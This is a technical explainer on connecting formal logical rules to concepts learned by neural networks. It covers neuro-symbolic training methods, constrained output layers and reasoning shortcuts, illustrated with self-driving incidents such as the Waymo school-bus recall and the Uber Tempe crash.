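# Connecting Formal Rules to the Concepts Neural Networks Learn

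## What it takes to connect a logical rule to a learned concept

A formal rule is a statement in a logical language. Its symbols combine by exact laws, so anyone who knows the value of each symbol can work out whether the rule holds. Engineers write such rules for railway signals, aircraft software and computer chips, and can prove that some of these systems never break them. A neural network learns from examples, and what it learns is a set of numerical scores with no written definitions. When a network supplies the values of a rule's symbols, a proof about the rule no longer guarantees what happens in the world, because the network may mark a symbol "true" when the thing it names is absent. Two fields work on this problem: neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, and formal verification, which proves properties of systems mathematically.

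### The rule

Take a self-driving car that must stop if a pedestrian or a red light is present, with a network that judges both from a dashboard camera. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use this example throughout their survey of the field. The building blocks of the rule are predicates, yes-or-no statements such as "a pedestrian is ahead". Propositional logic joins predicates with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), which gives:

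(pedestrian ∨ red_light) → stop

The two predicates have four possible combinations of true and false. The car must stop in three of them and may go only when both predicates are false.

A drive lasts longer than one moment, so engineers add temporal operators. "Always φ" is true of a drive if the statement φ is true at every moment of it, and "eventually φ" is true if φ is true at some moment, now or later. The safety rule for the car becomes:

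always ((pedestrian ∨ red_light) → stop)

A car that never leaves its garage satisfies this rule. To prevent this, a designer can add "always eventually go", which means that the car never stops for good. One moment in a recording can show that a car broke an "always" rule, but no finite recording can show that it broke an "eventually" rule, because the car might still move later.

### From camera image to true or false

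Nobody knows how to write "pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying what camera-based systems should do, explains that any grid of colour values between 0 and 255 counts as an image, but few such grids make sense, and no one can describe which ones do. Developers therefore let a network learn the concept from examples.

For each concept, the network computes a number z from the pixels. This number is high when the image resembles the examples that contained the concept and low otherwise. Typically, the last step converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In an example from Marconato and colleagues, one image scores 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, so z is about 2.2 and −1.4. A threshold then turns each score into a truth value. With a threshold of 0.5, "red light" is true, "pedestrian" is false, and the car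 stops. Some systems skip the threshold and calculate with the scores directly. If the scores are independent probabilities, the chance that at least one of the two things is present is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92.

The threshold discards information. Suppose the light turns green and its "red" score drops to nearly zero while the pedestrian score stays at 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5 the car may go, although the score still implies a one in five chance that someone is in the road. A threshold of 0.15 would stop the car, but it would also stop it for many shadows and signposts. Logic can't determine the right threshold, because it depends on how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian than to stop needlessly.

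The true predicate is what is actually the case, and the judged predicate is what the detector reports. Software can enforce the rule only on judged predicates. If it does so perfectly, the car breaks the real rule only when a pedestrian or a red light is present and the network detects neither. False alarms delay the car but don't break the rule. Mistaking a pedestrian for a red light doesn't break it either, so a network can learn to obey the rule while confusing the two concepts. Researchers call this failure a reasoning shortcut.

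### Three links that can fail

Three links connect what people want from the car to what it does on a particular street, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold. First, the written formula has to capture what people want. Second, the network's detector for each symbol in the formula has to respond to the thing that symbol stands for. Third, a detector that passed its tests has to keep working in use, including at night, in fog and among people dressed in ways the tests did not include.

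A failure of the formula came to light in the autumn of 2025 in the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Cars that were already stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights set off again before the lights were off. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the cause. The software also had features to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, a group that includes school buses. If the car, while yielding to the bus, came to the judgement that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle, it moved. People wanted

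always (bus_signals → stopped)

and the software in effect carried out

always ((bus_signals ∧ ¬impeding) → stopped).

The exception was already in the software but had not caused this behaviour before. On 20 August 2025, a release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the system began to evaluate "impeding" as true beside stopped buses. A flaw in a formula can therefore have no effect until a detector elsewhere in the system changes. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the behaviour. In response, it changed the order of priority and made other enhancements around school buses.

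That may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator said that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated every affected car. In at least one later incident, a different part of the process failed. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights on and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote human assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. These are preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle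 Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Reordering priorities would not have helped, because the rule received the value "false" for whether the bus had active signals, and a car that follows the rule exactly drives on in that case.

The detection system, rather than a person, supplied the wrong value in the fatal crash at Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB report, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling for a while on a bicycle. At each change of label it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It never labelled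 her a pedestrian. The NTSB traces this to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers, so in practice the symbol "pedestrian" had a narrower meaning than the word. Part of the fault therefore lay with the people who decided what the system should handle, and the investigators also found that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to react. The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

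Tests of automatic emergency braking show how the third link can fail. These systems detect a pedestrian and brake if the driver does not. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that, in tests by the American motoring organisation of that name, the share of night-time collisions the systems avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025. When the testers dressed the pedestrian target in the high-visibility clothing that roadside-assistance workers wear, the effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. In an earlier study of three cars from the 2023 model year, reported by Automotive Dive, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that reflective strips can hinder some systems. A formula and a detector that work well by day can therefore fail at night for a road worker in high-visibility clothing.

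A driving system that could detect when conditions were outside its tested range might slow down or hand over to a driver. NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software does this properly. In reduced visibility, the software allegedly fails to detect its degraded state and warn the driver. The agency's file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

When a car runs a red light, it can be hard to tell from outside whether it missed the signal or registered it and went anyway. In a separate inquiry into Tesla cars at red lights, NHTSA counted 18 complaints and one media report alleging that a car failed to stay stopped, failed to stop fully, or failed to detect and display the right signal. The agency's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), accordingly asks about the ability to "accurately detect" signals and the ability to "appropriately respond"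 to them.

### The form of a guarantee

Guarantees about such systems depend on the symbols being right and the model of the world holding. Under those conditions, the car never breaks the rule, or breaks it with at most a stated probability. Computer scientists write the strict version as a triple ⟨A, M, P⟩, which means that property P holds when component M runs in surroundings that satisfy assumption A. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this to vehicles with camera-based perception. It separates the camera and the network, which are hard to analyse precisely, from the controller and the physics of the vehicle, where established proof techniques work.

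For the running example, let A be "whenever a pedestrian or a red light is present, the network classifies at least one of them as present". Let M be a controller that stops the car whenever the network classifies either as present. The safety rule, P, then follows in one step. The only difficult part is establishing A, which is a claim about both the network and the street, and the proof of P provides no evidence for it.

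A proof about the car also depends on an accurate model of the world, or world model. At speed v and constant deceleration a, a car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 45 miles per hour, with braking of 7 metres per second squared, the limit in Uber's test system, that is about 29 metres. If the road is slippery and the tyres manage only half that deceleration, the distance doubles. A proof that assumed the shorter distance is still valid, but it no longer applies to the car. The NTSB's Tempe report includes a similarly conditional result. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was off during Uber's tests, and found that it would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensor operation.

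Where errors are unavoidable, the guarantee is probabilistic. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the network with a table of how likely it is to give each possible output in each state of the system. The table is used to calculate how likely the whole system is to break its rule, so the result is only as accurate as the table. Another approach is to define the concept with a second piece of software. *CAMUS* uses a simulator, so a pedestrian is whatever pattern of pixels the simulator draws for one, and the proof covers those patterns. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a learned decoder, a network that turns a description of a scene into an image. It describes its notion of correctness as "modulo the learned decoder", meaning relative to the images the decoder generates. If real pedestrians look different from the generated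 ones, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover them.

### Harnad's question and the engineer's

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the problem of connecting symbols to their meanings the "symbol grounding problem". *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) argues against the view that the mind is a symbol system, which manipulates tokens by explicit rules that refer only to the tokens' shapes. Harnad granted that people can interpret the tokens, but held that this interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the situation to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more entries and never to what anything means. He thought this would be hard for someone who already has a first language and impossible for someone who has none. Defenders of the symbolic view replied that one need only connect the symbols to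 the world in the right way, and Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition. He proposed grounding elementary symbols in learned or innate detectors that pick out the features distinguishing, say, horses from everything one could confuse with them. He saw neural networks as a natural candidate for learning those features.

Marconato and colleagues borrow Harnad's term for the engineering problem, and the architecture he sketched, with learned detectors below and symbols above, resembles the car in the example. But Harnad wanted to know how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, while the builder of a car can leave the meaning to the people who wrote the rule, provided that "pedestrian" comes out true when a pedestrian is there. This is easier in that it doesn't require understanding; a thermostat can track temperature without understanding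 anything. It is also harder, because it requires a low error rate, which understanding does not guarantee. The remote assistant in the Austin case presumably knew what a school bus is and still gave the wrong answer.

Marconato and colleagues also warn against trusting a symbol's name. In ordinary logic programming, a symbol called "pedestrian" means pedestrian because the programmer uses it that way. People assume the name is equally reliable in systems where training alone determines what the symbol responds to. If a verifier checks whether the car always stops for pedestrians, the result applies to whatever the network has learned to associate with that name, which may not be pedestrians.

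### The main views

Researchers disagree about how to connect a formal rule to a learned concept, and about whether it can be done. Many in neuro-symbolic AI build the rules into the network's training or output, hoping that a network that must obey a rule will also learn the concepts in it. Others measure the concept detector's error and account for it in the proof, or in a shield, a component that blocks actions that could break the rule. Others try to prove that the network itself obeys a rule about learned concepts, or to read those concepts from its activations, the numbers it computes internally. More cautious designers limit formal rules to facts that software can check directly, such as whether a program has opened a certain file. Some sceptics think words such as "harm" are too vague to define exactly, and others think a proof still has to assume that its symbols match the world.

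## Building rules into a network's training and output

A recording of a human driver shows whether the car stopped or went in each frame, without any annotation. Labeling the frames that contain a pedestrian is expensive because people have to go through the images by hand. A rule lets developers use the stop and go labels instead. If the driver stops exactly when a pedestrian or a red light is present, every "go" frame contains neither, and every "stop" frame contains at least one of the two. A network trained with the rule can therefore learn about pedestrians from data in which nobody has marked any.

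This is the best argument for learning rules and concepts together. Another is that networks trained only on examples often break rules that every training example obeyed. A third is that a rule applied during training can improve the network's concept detectors, whereas a correction applied afterward fixes only individual outputs.

Networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to their parameters, each slightly lowering a measure of error called the loss. A rule that is either true or false can't guide these changes, because a small shift in a network's score usually doesn't change whether the rule is true. Researchers therefore replace "true or false" with a number that varies smoothly, which they do in three main ways.

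### A penalty for breaking the rule

The lightest method adds a penalty during training and then drops the rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each score as the probability that its symbol is true. If one drew a truth value for every symbol with these probabilities, some draws would satisfy the rule α and others would not. Up to a constant factor, the semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of a draw that satisfies it:

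L(α, p) = −log Σ<sub>x ⊨ α</sub> Π<sub>i true in x</sub> p<sub>i</sub> · Π<sub>i false in x</sub> (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)

Here x runs over the combinations of truth values that satisfy α, and p<sub>i</sub> is the score of symbol i. The loss is zero when the rule is certain to hold.

Suppose the network in the running example, which gives 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, has a third output that gives 0.7 for "stop". If the scores are treated as independent probabilities, the rule (pedestrian ∨ red_light) → stop is broken when at least one of the two is present (probability 0.92) and the car does not stop (0.3). This has probability 0.276, so the rule holds with probability 0.724 and the penalty is −ln 0.724, or about 0.32. Raising the "stop" score to 0.95 cuts the penalty to about 0.05. Leaving it at 0.7 and lowering both concept scores to 0.1 cuts the penalty almost as much, to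 about 0.06. The penalty can therefore fall because the network brakes more readily or because it no longer detects the light. Developers add the penalty to an ordinary loss on labelled data and rely on the labels to keep the scores consistent with what the image shows.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. With only 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, accuracy rose from 78.5 to 98.4 percent. Most of that gain probably doesn't depend on logic, since an older technique that pushes a network towards confident answers reached 96.3 percent. When all the images were labelled, the rule made no difference.

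The penalty itself had a larger effect with a harder rule. The task was to find the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some connections missing, and the network gave one score per connection. Without the penalty, the network got 85.9 percent of the individual connections right, but only 7.0 percent of its outputs formed a path between the two points. With the penalty, 69.9 percent formed a path, and the share of all outputs that gave the correct path rose from 5.6 to 28.5 percent. About three in ten outputs still broke the rule, and nothing in the finished network prevents this.

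### Adding up the combinations that fit

Probabilistic logic keeps the rule in use after training. In the system that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) present in *DeepProbLog*, a network supplies the probabilities of the concepts and a logic program works out the answer. The rule then has to settle the action in every case, so Marconato and colleagues use a stronger version, in which the car stops if and only if a pedestrian or a red light is present. With the scores from the running example, and treating the two concepts as independent, the program gets:

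| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The probability of an action is the sum over all the combinations that lead to it, so "stop" gets 0.92. In general, for an image x, concepts c, an action y and a rule K:

P(y | x) = Σ<sub>c</sub> [1 if (c, y) satisfies K, otherwise 0] · P(c | x)

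Training on a "stop" frame pushes the 0.92 towards 1. A small rise in the red-light score increases the 0.92 by 0.8 times as much, and a small rise in the pedestrian score by only 0.1 times as much, because each concept changes the action only when the other is absent. Most of the correction therefore goes to the concept that already scores higher. If the frame shows a pedestrian and no red light, training strengthens the wrong concept.

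The method works very well in arithmetic. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a digit network on pairs of MNIST images labeled only with the sum of the two digits, not with the digits themselves, and put the definition of addition in the logic program. For a sum of 5, the program adds up the probabilities of six possible pairs, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0. The combined system learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network that sorted the pairs directly into the 19 possible sums. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers, with somewhat lower accuracy because errors accumulate.

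Addition is an easier case, however, because a sum of 0 can come only from two zeros. Once the network recognises zeros, a sum of 1 identifies the ones, and so on for the larger digits. The driving rule has no such starting point because it treats pedestrians and red lights alike.

The sum also takes a lot of computation, because k yes-or-no concepts have 2<sup>k</sup> combinations. To avoid listing them all, software can compile the rule into a circuit whose alternatives never overlap. For example, "pedestrian or red light" becomes "red light, or else no red light and a pedestrian". Replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication then gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 again. Semantic loss relies on the same circuits. For some rules, every known circuit is enormous, and much of the research in this field is about avoiding this problem.

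### Doing arithmetic with "and" and "or"

Fuzzy logic avoids the sum by giving every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replacing each connective with a formula. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, built a learning system on this idea. In the fuller version by Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), also called *Logic Tensor Networks*, a network computes the degree of truth of each predicate, and training adjusts the network until the rules come out as true as possible. The preferred formulas turn "not a" into 1 − a, "a and b" into ab, "a or b" into a + b − ab, and "if a then b" into 1 − a + ab. Other fuzzy logics use other formulas, and the running example comes out differently in them:

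| Reading | "a or b" | With 0.9 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, independent concepts | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.92 |
| Product fuzzy logic | a + b − ab | 0.92 |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | the larger of a and b | 0.90 |
| Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic | a + b, capped at 1 | 1.00 |

The numbers differ because two separate scores do not determine how often a pedestrian and a red light occur together. If pedestrians appeared only at red lights, the probability of at least one of the two would be 0.9. If they coincided as rarely as the scores allow, it would be 1. If they were independent, it would fall between these values. Fuzzy values are degrees of truth, not probabilities, so none of the formulas is wrong, but the choice affects what the network learns. On a "stop" frame, the Gödel formula corrects only the red-light score, and the Łukasiewicz formula corrects neither score because it is already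 at its cap.

The product formula matches the probability here only because each concept occurs once. The implication (pedestrian ∨ red_light) → stop is logically equivalent to (pedestrian → stop) ∧ (red_light → stop). With a "stop" score of 0.7, the product formulas give 0.724 for the first version, which is the correct probability, but 0.686 for the second. The second is wrong because "stop" occurs twice and the formulas multiply as if the two occurrences were independent. Xu and colleagues found an extreme case with a fuzzy version of the rule that an image shows exactly one digit. When the rule was written one way, its value was always 1, whatever the network's output, so it provided no training signal. Semantic loss has the same value for all logically equivalent versions of a rule.

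Rules about all frames raise a further problem, because Badreddine and colleagues compute "for all" as a kind of average in which large failures weigh more. In the version that squares the errors, a rule that holds fully in 99 frames and fails completely in one gets a truth value of 0.9. That value is useful for training, but a safety engineer would consider the rule broken. In exchange, Logic Tensor Networks can express rules about objects and their relations, such as "every person has a friend who is Italian", without adding up all the combinations. Marconato and colleagues note that avoiding this sum can make them faster, but that they also get stuck more easily in poor solutions.

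### Output layers that rule out violations

A constrained output layer is a final step in the network that can produce only outputs that satisfy the rule. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) build one in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. Their layer multiplies the network's probability for each combination of outputs by 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and by 0 if it doesn't, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. On the grid task, all of this layer's outputs were valid paths, compared with 75.2 percent for semantic loss, but only 37.6 percent of the layer's outputs were the correct path.

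In the earlier example, with 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.7 for "stop", the layer deletes the forbidden combinations, which together have probability 0.276, and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.724. The probability of stopping rises from 0.7 to 0.97. The probability of a red light also falls, from 0.9 to 0.87, because the layer adjusts the probability of every concept involved in a conflict.

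If the "stop" score is only 0.05, the result is dangerous. The network's highest-scoring combination, "red light, no pedestrian, go", violates the rule, so the layer removes it. The most probable remaining combination is "no red light, no pedestrian, go", with probability 0.076 before rescaling, so the layer outputs that. The car drives on, and the output satisfies the rule only because it no longer includes the red light. A design in which the concepts alone determine the action, as in DeepProbLog, can't fail in this way.

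In CCN+, a layer based on fuzzy logic, the designer decides which output is changed to satisfy a rule. According to *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026), the layer takes the outputs in a fixed order and adjusts each one to fit those before it, so a different order makes a different layer. For example, two orders can both satisfy the rule that a car stops at a red light, yet lead to different actions. If the concepts come first, the layer raises the "stop" score from 0.05 to 0.9 and the car stops. If the action comes first, the layer lowers the red-light score to 0.05 and the car goes.

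Newer layers handle more kinds of rules. In *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025) present a layer that guarantees a network's predictions meet conditions on continuous quantities. For example, it could keep a predicted position on the road and clear of obstacles. They tested the layer on real trajectory data.

### How often networks break the rules of the road

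The best-known test of such rules on driving video is *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022). It uses 22 videos of about eight minutes each, in which people drew a box around each road user and traffic light. Each box has some of 41 labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. The researchers wrote 243 rules by hand, keeping only rules that every human-labelled box satisfied. Most of the rules state that two labels exclude each other. For example, a traffic light can't be red and green at once, and it can't turn left (*Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, 2024, repeats the second example). Of about 2.2 trillion possible label combinations, the rules permit only about 5 million.

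These rules describe what is possible on a road, not how people ought to behave. The researchers left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always do so. They also dropped the rule that nothing moves both towards the car and away from it, because some human labels mistakenly marked things as doing both.

They then trained six video networks on the labels alone. Each network broke at least one rule in more than 90 percent of its predictions at every threshold tested between 0.1 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.9, the share was 99 percent. Two of the rules require labels to be present. Every box must contain some road user or traffic light, and everything except a traffic light must have a location. Few labels pass a high threshold, so many of the violations there are probably omissions rather than contradictions. But all six networks also labeled some traffic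 lights both red and green, even at a threshold of 0.5.

Giunchiglia and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. The first was a training penalty, computed with each of the three fuzzy logics in the table above. It often made the networks slightly more accurate, but it never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. The second was a solver that changed the finished predictions to satisfy all 243 rules, which took a few milliseconds at most. When the solver changed as few labels as possible, accuracy fell slightly. If a light is labeled both red and green, removing either label is one change, so minimizing changes doesn't favor removing the incorrect label. When the solver accounted for how reliable the network was on each label, accuracy stayed the same or rose.

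With the best combination of penalty and solver, the share of one network's predictions that broke the rules fell from at least 92 percent to zero. Its accuracy rose from 30.78 to 31.81 on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives credit for the right labels in roughly the right place, so the detector followed the rules but was still wrong very often. Accuracy can also fall. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which training with constraints made networks satisfy them much more often but predict less well.

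More recent work separates the effect of training with a rule from the effect of enforcing it. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, designed a layer that goes through the outputs in order and, where the network's first choice would break a rule, moves its scores just far enough to make a permitted choice come out on top. They tested it on terrain maps from the video game Warcraft II, where the task is to predict the cheapest route from corner to corner. On maps of 30 by 30 squares, the results were:

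| Network | Valid routes | Cheapest route found |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Layer in training only | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Layer in use only | 100% | 11.5% |
| Layer in training and in use | 100% | 12.1% |

Nearly all the benefit came from enforcing the rule when the network was used. A network trained with the layer but run without it did hardly better than one that had never had it. This is evidence that networks don't absorb a rule by training under it, at least in this task, where the training data already contained the right route for every map. The results with 100 labelled digits and with sums as the only labels suggest that training with a rule helps most when labels are scarce. The older layers that guarantee valid outputs ran out of time on the large maps, so scale used to be a reason to do without guarantees. CASPER did not run out of time, although the computation needed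 to prepare its rules can still grow exponentially when many outputs constrain one another.

### What the guarantee covers

A constrained output layer guarantees that, for every image, the concepts and action the network outputs together satisfy the rule. This guarantee follows from the layer's arithmetic, so it holds in fog, at night and on streets unlike any in the training data. Semantic loss does not guarantee this. Logic Tensor Networks use the rule when they choose an output but may still break it, as Marconato and colleagues point out.

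In DeepProbLog the action is consistent with the probabilities of the concepts, but it may not match the concepts after thresholding. If a red light and a pedestrian each have probability 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 marks both as absent. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the car stops. Someone who reads only the thresholded concepts would see no reason to stop, although the calculation is correct and stopping is the cautious choice.

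None of these guarantees ensures that the predicted concepts are true of the scene. Suppose low sun washes out a red light, and the network assigns a probability of 0.03 to a red light and 0.02 to a pedestrian. The probability of "stop" is then about 0.05, so the car drives through the light. The output "no red light, no pedestrian, go" still satisfies the rule. Checking outputs against the rule would not reveal a reasoning shortcut either.

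Rules expose some errors. If a box is labelled both red and green, at least one label is wrong, and a system can detect this without knowing the light's actual colour. But the 243 rules in ROAD-R apply only to the boxes a network draws, so they cannot detect its failure to draw a box around a pedestrian.

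## Why obeying a rule does not teach a network the right concepts

Suppose the network in the running example reports a red light whenever the camera shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. The car then stops for every red light and every pedestrian, and drives on when the road is clear. Each action matches what the human driver did, each output satisfies the rule, and the training loss is at its minimum. Gradient descent therefore doesn't correct the network, even though "red light" now covers pedestrians and "pedestrian" has no meaning.

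This is a reasoning shortcut, the failure on which the survey by Marconato and colleagues concentrates.

### Counting the wrong meanings that fit

The definition leaves pixels aside and looks only at what the network reports in each true situation. A remapping assigns to every combination of true concepts the combination that the network reports. It is a reasoning shortcut if it is wrong for at least one combination but still produces the correct label for every combination in the training data. For the rule "stop if and only if a red light or a pedestrian is present", the correct remapping and two shortcuts look like this:

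| Actually present | Correct | Swapped | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | neither |
| red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light |
| both | both | both | red light |

In every column, the first row leads to "go" and the other three lead to "stop", so stop and go labels cannot distinguish the columns.

There are many more such columns. Only "neither" leads to "go", so the first row has one possible entry. Each of the other three rows can contain any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". That makes 1 × 3³ = 27 remappings that fit all the labels, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. This count assumes that all four combinations occur in training and that the network can learn any remapping.

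The general formula goes back to Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Let β(c) be the label that the rule assigns to the concepts c, and let α be a remapping. Then:

number of shortcuts = Σ<sub>α</sub> [1 if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data, otherwise 0] − 1

The −1 removes the correct remapping. Under the same two assumptions, a label shared by M combinations multiplies the total by M<sup>M</sup>. If the car also has to stop for stop signs, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises from 26 to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542.

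In another small example from the survey, the input is two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is whether the digits differ (the logical operation XOR). Two combinations of digits lead to each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 remappings fit the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network has to process each image separately, only one shortcut remains, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. More labels of this kind would never rule it out, because flipping both digits doesn't change whether they differ.

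*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If the only requirement is that two digits add up to 3, a network can meet it while reading every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1. The driving rule has the same kind of symmetry between "red light" and "pedestrian". A designer can look for such swaps before training, but finding none does not rule out shortcuts.

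### When labels do settle the concepts

Some rules allow no shortcuts. If the driver did something different in each of the four situations, every label would point to a single combination. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the count of shortcuts is zero, every network that fits the labels perfectly has learned the true concepts.

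The theorem assumes that the label depends on the image only through the true concepts, that each image shows unambiguously which concepts are present, and that the rule gives exactly one label for each combination of concepts. Its fourth assumption, called extremality, concerns networks that divide their probability between two combinations with different labels. Such a network must not be more confident of a label than it would be if it put all its probability on one of the combinations. DeepProbLog and semantic loss satisfy this condition. The condition is needed because the formula counts only remappings that assign a single combination to each true one. Without it, a network could fit the labels with a mixture of combinations that the formula does not count.

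Street scenes can violate the second assumption, since a parked van can hide half a pedestrian. The zero-count requirement is even harder to meet. BDD-OIA, a dashcam image dataset often used to study shortcuts, has four yes-or-no actions and 20 yes-or-no concepts. The actions allow at most 16 different labels, while the concepts allow about a million combinations. Some combinations can't occur, such as a light that is red and green at once, but many still have to share a label.

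The survey restates a theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024): if any label in the data fits more than one combination of concepts, a sufficiently flexible network can have zero label error and an unbounded concept error. Suppose a frame shows only a pedestrian, and the network gives "red light only" a probability of 0.999999 and "pedestrian only" the remaining 0.000001. Both combinations lead to "stop", so "stop" has probability 1 and the label loss is zero. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true combination, −ln(0.000001), or about 13.8, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. The logarithm is what makes the loss unbounded, so the term sounds worse than it is. It means that the network can choose the right action in every "stop" frame while getting the concepts wrong each time.

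Restricting the network can change this. When a single network reads each of two digits separately and is trained on all pairs of digits, we can test whether the labels determine the digits by pairing each digit with itself and checking that every such pair gives a different label. Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all have different sums. XOR fails because two 0s and two 1s both give the label 0. For rules on two digits that pass, the survey reports an upper bound on the digit error that is proportional to the square root of the label error, so cutting the label error to a hundredth cuts the bound to a tenth. This is why the addition experiments with DeepProbLog succeeded.

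### More images and other architectures

New training data reduces the number of shortcuts only if it contains new combinations. Suppose the training frames never show a pedestrian and a red light together. The network can then output any of the four combinations for that situation, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 remappings fit, and 35 of them are shortcuts. Adding frames that show both reduces the number of shortcuts to 26. Further frames make no difference, because each repeats one of the four situations.

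In arithmetic, well-chosen examples can do much more. If a network is trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, it can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 determines 5. Given that, 5 + 3 = 8 determines 3 and 4 + 5 = 9 determines 4, and then 2 + 3 = 5 determines 2.

Changing the method of applying the rule doesn't help either. Marconato and colleagues (2023) showed that methods based on probabilistic logic, penalties and fuzzy logic share the same shortcuts. Once a network is certain about its concepts, every correct method derives the same label from them, so a remapping of the concepts that fits the labels under one method fits them under all. The methods differ only in how they treat uncertain concepts.

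### How often networks take shortcuts

Training can go wrong because 27 remappings are tied, but this count doesn't measure how often it does. Training might still arrive at the correct remapping, for instance because pedestrians look so unlike traffic lights that it is easier for a network to keep them apart.

To measure this, researchers need tasks in which they know both the rule and the true concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents eight such tasks under the name rsbench. They include sums of handwritten digits, logic puzzles with coloured shapes, BDD-OIA, and a synthetic set of traffic scenes. A tool in the suite estimates the number of shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a network. It writes the requirement that a remapping fit all the labels as a logical formula, then approximates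 the number of solutions. To keep the formula manageable, the tool assumes that the network extracts each concept separately, so the true number can be higher for a more flexible network.

The suite also measures "collapse", roughly the share of concept combinations that a network never outputs. The merged shortcut in the table above outputs only two of the four combinations and scores 0.5. The swapped shortcut outputs all four and scores 0, the same as a correct network, so only a comparison with concept labels would reveal the swap.

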